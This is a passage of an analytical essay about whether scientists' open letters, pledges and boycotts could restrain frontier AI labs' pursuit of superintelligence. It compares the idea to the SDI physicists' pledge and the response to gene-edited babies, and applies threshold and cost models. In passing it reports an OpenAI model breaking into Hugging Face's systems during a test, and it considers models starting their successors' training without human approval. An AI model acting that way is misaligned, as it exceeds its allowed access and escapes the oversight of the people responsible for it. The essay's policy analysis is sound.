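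Anthropic's official reply was more conventional. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and referred to its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, which Anthropic had weakened in February, sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen its protections.

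Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that month called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement should proceed "very carefully, if at all". Coxon seems to have greatly amplified an existing discussion rather than moved the industry's leaders toward caution. Pachocki had spoken two days before Coxon resigned, and Amodei's essay shared its theme, and the verb in its title, with the July letter.

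On 8 October Yoshua Bengio appealed to individual employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His request differs from everything in the table because a reader can comply alone, the same day, without a publisher or a government. It contradicts the reasoning of many safety staff at these companies, who think that someone careful should work there. No mass departure seems to have followed, though some employees may have left quietly, and people rarely announce that they turned down a job offer.

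Money was one reason to stay. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put Anthropic employees' combined holdings at $232 billion after the company went public in November, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are surely very unevenly distributed. People who resign can normally keep the shares they already earned, but they give up those they would have received by staying.

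### The lawsuit over support for a slowdown

On 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers argue that when leaders of competing companies publicly supported slower development, they were in effect agreeing to restrict what they sell.

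American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and plaintiffs must show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that it is not enough to allege that competitors behaved alike. Several executives saying in the same summer that AI is moving too fast looks more like a shared opinion than a deal, particularly since their companies kept releasing models. No court seems to have ruled on the claim yet.

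The suit could still affect how people write such letters. Since the 1960s, the courts have generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. "Pacing the Frontier" is a request to the government, so its signers are fairly safe. The 2023 pause letter asked the labs to jointly stop training, and called for governments to step in only if the labs didn't. Labs that complied might have been open to this kind of suit.

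Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

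The text most like the 2022 condemnation of Kilcher appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised it, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), though many people will have learned of it from the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

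*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. The signers say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject what they see as a reckless power grab justified by appeals to the greater good.

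The Future of Life Institute quoted different words in its announcement, saying the signers called on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The institute probably had an earlier draft. The final version is vaguer, since a legislator could at least try to curb a company's political influence. Like the people who condemned GPT-4chan, the signers didn't ask any particular person to do anything.

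The site lists about 90 signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, signed alongside Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI. Hendrycks said in a statement that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

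The signers could agree because the text begins by attributing the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so a person can sign without believing it. Pinker, whose name comes first, had spent part of the autumn arguing that AI might not be so dangerous, as Alexander (2026) complained in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He could consistently hold that a company which believes such things should not behave as Anthropic does. The list therefore isn't evidence that the signers fear recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute opened its announcement by claiming that "experts agree" self-improvement will rapidly create systems nobody can control, but at least some of the people it then named disagree.

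None of the November signers lists a leading AI lab as a current employer, while nearly everyone on the July letter did. A few used to work at one, and some are respected AI researchers, such as Thomas Dietterich and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Many more are mathematicians, philosophers, lawyers and campaigners, a mix similar to that of the 2020 letter. Several also run or have founded AI companies. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which Hendrycks had advised, and Anthropic's rivals might profit from damage to its reputation. Hendrycks had signed the 2023 statement on extinction with Babuschkin, Tribe, Amodei and Kaplan, so former co-signers were now on opposite sides.

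### The charges against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) introduced the statement as a challenge to the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own documents. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for the share sale that Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code, and that the company "may imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its scaling policy defines as dramatic. It also told prospective investors that this work gives it a competitive advantage. Securities law requires companies to describe both their strengths and their risks in such a filing, which partly explains the mixture of boasts and warnings. Regardless of the filing, Anthropic is pursuing something its chief executive says may be too dangerous to pursue at all.

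The charge about safety pledges is also well founded. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described this as dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the ordinary harm chatbots do now. The word "quietly" is less fair, since CNN reported the change at the time.

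The accusation of self-serving lobbying is harder to judge, because a company can want weaker rules than its critics do without having a selfish motive. Anthropic would not support a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed several provisions, and the Future of Life Institute says experts overwhelmingly criticised a draft federal bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October 2026. But the company endorsed the safety law that California passed in 2025.

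The signers say in the introduction to their statement that Anthropic's rivals are building the same thing, but they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further and called Anthropic "the most guilty" of all the AI companies. His claim is hard to reconcile with the previous year's complaints about xAI, which had released a frontier model without publishing any safety tests.

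Nate Soares, another signer, gave the most careful version of the case the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He left open whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but argued that anyone who thinks so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. As an example of failing this duty, he described a September television interview in which Amodei was asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once.

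### Anthropic's response and its December paper

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. On the day trading began, more than 100 people, including Coxon, demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters for a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson replying to critics in general, who said the company wants a "race to the top on safety" and remains true to its vision.

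NPR reports that Amodei promised that day to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He also compared AI progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles per hour and can now go at 200, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). He said Anthropic has decided to drive at 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on building the model properly. By his figures, the company is going slower than it could but 50% faster than it used to, while critics who wanted it to slow down had hoped for less than 60. His promise is also unilateral, like the one the company withdrew in February.

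The statement did not deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for a public offering, and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. By 28 November its value had fallen to nearer $1 trillion, but AI shares had been falling generally that month, so there is no reason to think the statement was responsible.

On 4 December, Kaplan published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* for Anthropic. He wrote that in recent years better algorithms have improved models' abilities more than additional computing power has. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every competitor, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

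The signers of the 2023 letter set their limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but never said how to measure power. Regulators like to count training operations because the count can be checked without judging how capable a model is. California's 2025 law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a limit on AI development at that level would have missed most of Anthropic's models in 2026.

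Kaplan had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and his paper, which helps measure the race more accurately, is the kind of groundwork that letter called for. It has much less to do with the November statement, whose signers wanted Anthropic to stop racing.

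## Whether the same pattern could restrain work on superintelligence

Springer turned down the Harrisburg paper and Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, in both cases while researchers were objecting loudly. Anyone who hopes that similar objections could hold back superintelligence is arguing from analogy. The argument has six premises:

1. There is a nameable object to condemn.
2. Most of the profession agrees that it is wrong.
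3. A gatekeeper can refuse it at low cost.
4. The people doing the work need the signers' esteem or labour.
5. Nobody else takes up the work that deterred people abandon.
6. The condemnation comes before the harm.

If all six premises are true, condemnation by peers should be able to restrain the work. Premises 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. Kilcher needed nothing from his critics, but Hugging Face could block his model while losing almost nothing. The Linux researchers seem to have backed down because they needed the kernel developers. A campaign against superintelligence therefore needs the other four premises to hold, and it needs either objectors the labs depend on or someone who can block the work while losing little.

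### Naming the object

Nobody has built superintelligence, so there is no paper to reject or model to delete. Some critics of the labs don't believe anyone ever will. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport blames present harms on "reckless experiments motivated by the pursuit of superintelligence". He could hardly sign a statement that treats superintelligence as a real prospect, but he might well sign one about the experiments.

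People can condemn a technology before it exists. In 1985 physicists began to organise against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, while it was still mostly research. A Pentagon office gave out SDI grants, so professors knew whether a grant came from the programme. But work toward superintelligence is much harder to separate from the rest of a lab's business, because the same engineers and training runs also produce its next chatbot.

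The labs make the critics' task a little easier by announcing what they want to build. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called his next company Safe Superintelligence. Critics can condemn an announced aim in a statement, but a researcher at one of these companies would still have to work out which of their upcoming tasks the statement covers.

### Agreement about the goal and about the research

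Surveys of AI researchers show wide concern about advanced AI, but nothing close to a consensus against building it. Physicists in the 1980s were closer to agreement about missile defence, though they agreed about only part of it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, in Physics Today, reports that the physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 percent. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. Most of the profession would therefore have agreed with a petition against deployment, but not with one against all the research.

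AI researchers could easily divide in the same way, with most opposing the release of a superintelligence that nobody can control and most supporting the experiments that lead to it. Physicists could take this position comfortably because a laser in a laboratory threatens no one. It is less comfortable in AI, where a sufficiently capable model may do harm before anyone releases it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, did so during a test. Opposing only the release would not address that risk.

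### How objections spread, or fail to

Even wide agreement may produce no visible protest, because most people would rather not be the first to object. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each member of a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is a riot, but the model is also meant for strikes and other decisions in which the risk to each person depends on how many others join in.

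Imagine 100 researchers who all dislike a project. One will object publicly even if nobody else does, so that person's threshold is 0. Another will object once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on, up to one who will object only once the other 99 have. The first objection triggers the second, those two trigger the third, and eventually all 100 have objected.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first researcher still objects, but nobody is left who will act after a single objection, so the protest ends with one person. The two groups hold almost the same opinions, but a journalist would report a revolt in the first profession and one unhappy researcher in the second.

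Granovetter wrote the process as an equation. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share who have acted by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the protest stops growing when F(r) = r. He tried the equation on 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, about six people at most ended up acting. Once the standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are, passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread helps because it includes more people who will act early. The average willingness to object was the same throughout.

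Luck also affects whether researchers speak up. Suppose a large profession has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and 100 of its members happen to work at one lab. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them has a threshold of zero, and a 14 percent chance that exactly one does and nobody will follow that person. In about half of such labs, therefore, at most one researcher would speak up, even though everyone would if the lab's thresholds were spread exactly evenly. An executive who takes the silence for approval may be badly wrong.

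The employees most willing to quit over safety are probably also those with the lowest thresholds for joining a protest. If they resign quietly, the company loses the people who would have started a joint protest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic publicly, so his former colleagues could at least count him as one person who had acted.

### What a signed letter adds

In Granovetter's model, everyone can see how many people have already objected, but employees inside a company often can't. Suppose two engineers would each refuse to work on a project if the other refused too. Even if each hears privately that the other is willing to refuse, both may still turn up for work, because neither knows whether the other has heard. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe models people in this position, who join in only if they expect the total to reach their own threshold and so have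 to think about what the others know.

A public letter solves the engineers' problem by creating common knowledge. Both engineers can read it, each knows that the other can read it, and so on. This is why a letter can change behaviour without making a new argument. The organisers of the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* say they want to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence. The physicists who refused SDI money had a similar purpose. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a teaching text on research ethics, points out that they could have refused the money silently, so they signed to let Congress and the public know.

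Instead of collecting names one at a time, organisers could ask people to sign on condition that a certain number of others do, and publish nothing until that number is reached. In Granovetter's second group, the protest stopped at one person, but everybody would be willing to object if the other 99 did, so a conditional letter would collect all 100 signatures.

Names also influence people more than a total does. Granovetter gave an example in which a friend's decision counts twice as much as a stranger's. One person in a group of 100 will join once half the group has, and 48 people have joined so far. If 15 of that person's 20 friends in the group are among the 48, the share they perceive rises from 48 percent to 63/120, or 52.5 percent, and they join. People who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously added to its total, but their friends could not recognise them.

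Experiments give some support to the idea of a sudden tipping point. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes a study in which a committed minority of about a quarter could overturn a convention the rest of the group had settled on. In one case, adding a single person turned complete failure into success. A minority of 22 or 23 percent would have looked hopeless to its own members. However, the participants had only a small social convention to give up. Signers of the July letter were asked to give up nothing, while a lab employee who stops work on a model may give up a career and a great deal of money, so thresholds for refusing to work must be far higher than thresholds for signing.

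### When a gatekeeper gives in

Suppose that a gatekeeper cares only about money. It should give in when

p × L > V

where V is what the work is worth to it, L is what it would lose if the condemnation hurt it, and p is how much standing by the work raises the chance of that loss.

Suppose a conference paper is worth $5,000 in fees and sales to its publisher, but keeping it adds a 10 percent chance of losing $200,000 because authors and reviewers go elsewhere. The expected loss is $20,000, so the publisher should drop the paper. Now suppose a model is worth $5 billion in profit to a lab, and critics have the same 10 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage, 50,000 times the publisher's potential loss. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the lab should keep the model. Cancelling it would make financial sense only if the critics had a better than even chance of doing that damage.

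These figures are invented, but the proportions are reasonable, and they show that what critics ask for matters as much as how hard they press. If the model earns its $5 billion evenly over a year, a two-week delay costs about $190 million, and a proper safety report might cost $1 million. A company that expects to lose $1 billion by ignoring its critics would have reason to publish the report and accept the delay, but not to cancel the model. Similar reasoning may explain why xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 after researchers at rival labs complained, but kept selling the model.

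The model leaves out conscience, as well as pride, which can make a gatekeeper more stubborn. The people who run frontier labs might give up profits to avoid a catastrophe, and a letter could in principle make them take the danger more seriously. But they have known about it for years. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before he co-founded OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wouldn't learn anything about the risk from a peer letter that he hasn't written himself. The letter could still change his mind about whether other labs would stop if his did. Several of these executives seem to keep going because they believe the others wouldn't.

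### The physicists who refused Star Wars money

Thousands of scientists refused to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in the 1980s. Their pledge began at Cornell and the University of Illinois in 1985, after the SDI office had started recruiting academics. Signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. They argued that the SDI office wanted well-known universities partly because their names would help the programme win support in Congress.

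By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including a majority of the faculty in 59 physics departments. The signers made up 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. More than 500 British scientists, including 22 Fellows of the Royal Society, made a similar promise (The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*). No condemnation of an AI paper or model has come close to this support from eminent scientists who agreed with one another and promised to act.

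James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, replied that the pledge would have no impact because most of the signers worked in fields that were "not germane" to the programme. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had a point. A theorist who studies the early universe gives up little by refusing money for missile defence. At Cornell, where the pledge began, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineers were still interested in SDI contracts in late 1985, chiefly those who worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams (Physics Today).

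Scientists at government and industrial laboratories, many of whom worked on SDI, wrote a separate letter. More than 1,600 had signed it by June 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun*. They asked Congress to slow the growth of the programme's funding, but did not pledge to refuse any of it. Laboratory staff seldom choose where their money comes from, so for some of them that pledge would have meant promising to resign.

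Forty years later, AI researchers have divided in the same way. The people who condemned Anthropic in November 2026 can withhold little that the labs need, while those who signed the July letter, like the laboratory scientists of 1986, asked Washington for help and stayed in their jobs. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Since Amodei signed it himself, he is unlikely to fear losing his employees' esteem over it.

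Signing the physicists' pledge could also be risky. The under secretary of defense, Donald Hicks, had told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he didn't much want to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". The Pentagon then controlled 73 percent of federal spending on research and development. Some opponents of SDI also disliked the pledge. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor with deep concerns about the programme, urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). At Cornell, opponents of SDI dropped the idea of banning the research from campus, so the pledge bound only those who chose to sign it.

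### Replacing the people who refuse

The pledge had little effect on the amount of research because plenty of other scientists wanted the money. The SDI office's university division received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 percent of them.

If D is the share of the work that deterred people give up, and S is the share of that work which others take over, then

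net reduction = D × (1 − S)

Suppose 6,000 people would have applied without the pledge, and it persuaded half of them not to. D is then 50 percent. But the office could pay for only about 300 projects and still had 3,000 proposals to choose from, so S is 100 percent and the net reduction is zero. The pledge would have had to deter more than 95 percent of the 6,000 before the office ran short of proposals. It may have lowered the quality of the funded projects well before that, if the best physicists were the ones who refused.

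Frontier labs have less spare talent. They compete fiercely for the few people who know how to train the largest models, which suggests that those people are hard to replace. If everyone at Anthropic who signed the July letter (about 10 percent of the staff) resigned, and the company replaced 80 percent of their work within a year, the net loss of work would be 2 percent. If it replaced only 30 percent, because many of the signers are senior, the loss would be 7 percent. Neither loss would stop the company, though either might delay a model by some weeks.

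The real effect could be smaller for several reasons. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for another frontier lab moves the work without reducing it, and customers can switch just as easily if one lab slows down. The labs' own models can also increasingly do the work of programmers who leave. If that trend continues, staff will lose much of their power to slow the work by refusing to do it, so a threat to refuse would be more effective now than in a few years.

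The formula also counts all work alike. If careful people leave and less careful ones replace them, a lab could do slightly less work but do it more dangerously. Many safety researchers give this as their reason for staying. The argument is serious, but almost anyone in any job could use it, and it is hard to imagine what would persuade someone who holds it to leave.

### Whether the pledge slowed the programme

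The physicists also wanted to influence Congress, and may have had more success there. John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois petition, told The Christian Science Monitor that he hoped to slow the programme's growth so that Congress would have time to reassess it and drop it (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*). In September 1986 a Senate committee approved $3.4 billion of the $4.8 billion the administration had requested for the following year (Associated Press, *Senate Committee Cuts ‘Star Wars’ Funding*).

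However, Congress was already giving SDI less than requested before the pledge existed. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, found that appropriations fell short of requests by between 20 and 36 percent in every fiscal year from 1985 to 1993, and by 29 percent on average. Congress settled the first of those budgets in the autumn of 1984. The auditors also called the requests unrealistic, so the gap overstates how much work Congress prevented. By January 1987 Physics Today's *SDI* was reporting that the programme had lost momentum because of concerns about cost and feasibility. Physicists had helped to raise doubts about feasibility through reports and testimony as well as petitions, and nobody can say how much the signatures added.

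The Star Wars programme also continued for longer than its critics had hoped. In November 1991 Congress gave it $4.15 billion, its largest budget up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* (1991), though President Bush had by then narrowed its task to stopping limited attacks. The defense secretary announced "the end of the Star Wars era" in May 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the United States had spent $30.4 billion on the programme. The United States never deployed the space shield, but the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War explain that more easily than the pledge does.

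This is a discouraging precedent for AI. The physicists opposed a named programme with a single funder, whose budget elected politicians voted on every year. They had a large majority against deploying it and public promises to refuse the money, but at best they helped to slow the programme. Opponents of superintelligence have less agreement on their side and face several companies that raise their own money.

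### The scientists who condemned gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biologist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had just been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had targeted a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The same day, more than 100 Chinese scientists (122 according to Sixth Tone, 124 according to BioCentury) published a letter calling the experiment "crazy". They wanted the authorities to "quickly enact strict regulation" and investigate the case fully, according to BioCentury's *Chinese researchers rebuke scientist for CRISPR babies* (2018).

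By the next day, the Chinese government had ordered an immediate investigation (Detrick, 2018, in *How the World Reacted to Claim of China’s Genetically Engineered Babies*). In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). He was also banned from reproductive medicine for life. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

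The signers made two clear demands, and the government met both. But the news had embarrassed China all over the world, and it's hard to believe the government would have left He Jiankui alone without the letter. The letter probably made it easier to present the investigation as something Chinese scientists wanted, and it may have had no other effect on the verdict.

It also came too late for the children, as the twins were already born and Xinhua's report of the trial mentions a third edited baby. Most scientists in the field had considered such an experiment unacceptable for years, but that did not stop He Jiankui. The organisers of an international summit on gene editing that week said that he had "failed to conform with international norms" (KFF Health News' *‘Deeply Disturbed’ Scientists Call For Halt To Practice Of Gene-Editing Embryos*). George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School,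 nevertheless defended the principle that scientists should regulate themselves (Michigan Public, 2018), and the summit's organisers decided against calling for a moratorium.

More encouragingly, no one seems to have announced another birth from an edited embryo in the eight years since. The prison sentence probably deterred people more than the letter did, but the disapproval must have helped, since a doctor who tried it would have trouble finding colleagues, a clinic or a journal.

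The restraint is now under strain. Tangermann reported in June 2026, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage for research. Several American companies want to go further. Two of them, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, closed within the past year, one for lack of money and the other after its founders quarrelled, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a *Financial Times* report. Another, Preventive, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman. Within months of Manhattan's closure, one of its founders, Cathy Tie, had started Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Substitution can evidently be slow. It took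 years and wealthy backers, and in this case Tie resumed work she had abandoned herself.

Gene editing is easier to restrain than AI for two reasons. Implanting an edited embryo is a single act, so a court can rule on whether it happened. The profession could also respond to a bad first case by punishing the person responsible and deterring the next one. If the people who fear extinction from superintelligence are right, there may be no chance to respond after the first case. That is a strong reason to condemn the work early, but early condemnations are the least persuasive because the signers have no victim to point to. The physicists and the Chinese scientists each illustrate one half of this problem.

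Accidents that do real but limited harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, could help restrain work on superintelligence. According to *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, people who have been hurt, betrayed or put out of work by AI could form a lasting movement that stigmatises the researchers and companies responsible. Labs would be more vulnerable to such a movement than a lone programmer like Kilcher, because they need recruits, investors, landlords and electricity. This is the best case for the analogy, though the movement would rely far more on the general public than on the researchers' peers.

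### Targets that would suit a condemnation better

Critics could object to something narrower than superintelligence, such as a single training run, which has a start date, a location and an enormous cost. Stopping the run would prevent a model from existing. But outsiders rarely hear of a run until it is over, and Kaplan's figures suggest that they can't identify the dangerous ones by size. The lab's own staff would know which run to object to, though many of them have presumably agreed to keep such information confidential.

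A release that breaks a published safety commitment is much easier to condemn. Both the commitment and the release date are on record, so people can agree that a company broke its word without agreeing about extinction. Editors have retracted face studies over missing ethics approval for much the same reason. Complying is also a small burden, which is why modest pressure can work in the gatekeeper model.

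Companies can escape this kind of criticism by promising less, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Critics who denounce only broken promises will also punish only the labs that make promises. It would be wiser to hold all companies to commitments they made together, such as those at the 2024 Seoul summit, which no company can quietly rewrite alone. Even so, a lab could still build a superintelligence while publishing every report on time.

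A programme to automate AI research is closest to what the critics fear. Like SDI, it is a declared effort with a purpose, and most of the researchers interviewed about it in 2025 considered it one of the most serious risks from AI. But automation has come gradually, from suggesting a line of code to writing nearly all of it, and an engineer who uses Claude to fix a bug is taking part in a small way.

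A condemnation would therefore have to specify which part of the programme is unacceptable. Signers might declare it unacceptable for a lab to let its models design and start the training of their successors without a person approving each run. An employee would know whether this was happening, and an auditor could check the company's records. Someone like Newport could sign, because the statement is about careless experiments and doesn't assume that superintelligence is possible. But a lab could easily satisfy the rule by having somebody click a button a hundred times a day, so the signers would also need to specify what that person must understand before approving a run.

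A demand to restrain work on superintelligence would meet much more resistance than a demand for paperwork. Anthropic expects a competitive advantage from such work, which makes V very large in the gatekeeper's calculation. The demands that labs would accept most readily do the least to restrain superintelligence, and this seems true of every target.

### Who is left to refuse

A lab that trains, publishes and sells its own models doesn't need a publisher like Springer or a host like Hugging Face, which could refuse its work. But other people can still withhold things it does need.

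A frontier lab's staff are the nearest equivalent to a gatekeeper. They know enough to object to the right thing at the right moment, and they can do so without resigning. If a few dozen people with rare skills declined to work on one project but continued their other work, they would be hard to replace quickly and awkward to dismiss. Conditional signatures would suit them well. But many of them own shares that will be worth more if the project succeeds, and no frontier lab is known to have abandoned a model because its employees refused to build it.

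Computing suppliers could in theory stop a training run, because few companies make the most advanced chips or rent them out in sufficient numbers. Some of those companies have invested in the labs, and Google runs one itself. A supplier that turned away a customer worth billions would give up far more than Hugging Face did when it blocked a free model, and the customer would go to a competitor. Suppliers are therefore more useful for enforcing a government's decision than for acting alone.

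Investors can end a small company without meaning to, as Bootstrap Bio's failure to raise more money shows. A large lab has too many investors for that. When one shareholder sells on principle, another buys, and the sale affects the lab only if the price falls far enough to make it harder to raise money or keep staff. Going public does at least require a lab to describe its risks in writing, which gives its critics evidence.

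Unlike all of these, an insurer can refuse cover without taking a moral position. It only has to expect claims to exceed premiums. A signed statement by experts might help it by showing what careful practitioners regard as acceptable, and a court could use the statement in the same way to decide whether a lab had been negligent. Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe as large as the signers of these letters fear, and a company worth a trillion dollars can choose to go without cover for many smaller losses.

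Only a government can bind every lab in a country at once. Another domestic lab couldn't then take over work that one had stopped, and a company that stopped wouldn't lose customers to a domestic rival that continued. Foreign labs could still continue, so a national rule would need some agreement between countries, which a government that sees AI as a source of military strength may not want. The US government itself sponsored the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the physicists who opposed it had to appeal to one branch of government against another.

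The Chinese scientists of 2018 had a government that wanted to act and a court that could already convict someone for practising medicine illegally. Even an official fully persuaded by the letters against superintelligence would have far fewer means to act. No country is known to prohibit building it, and the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were still asking Washington to help develop methods for checking whether a lab has slowed down.
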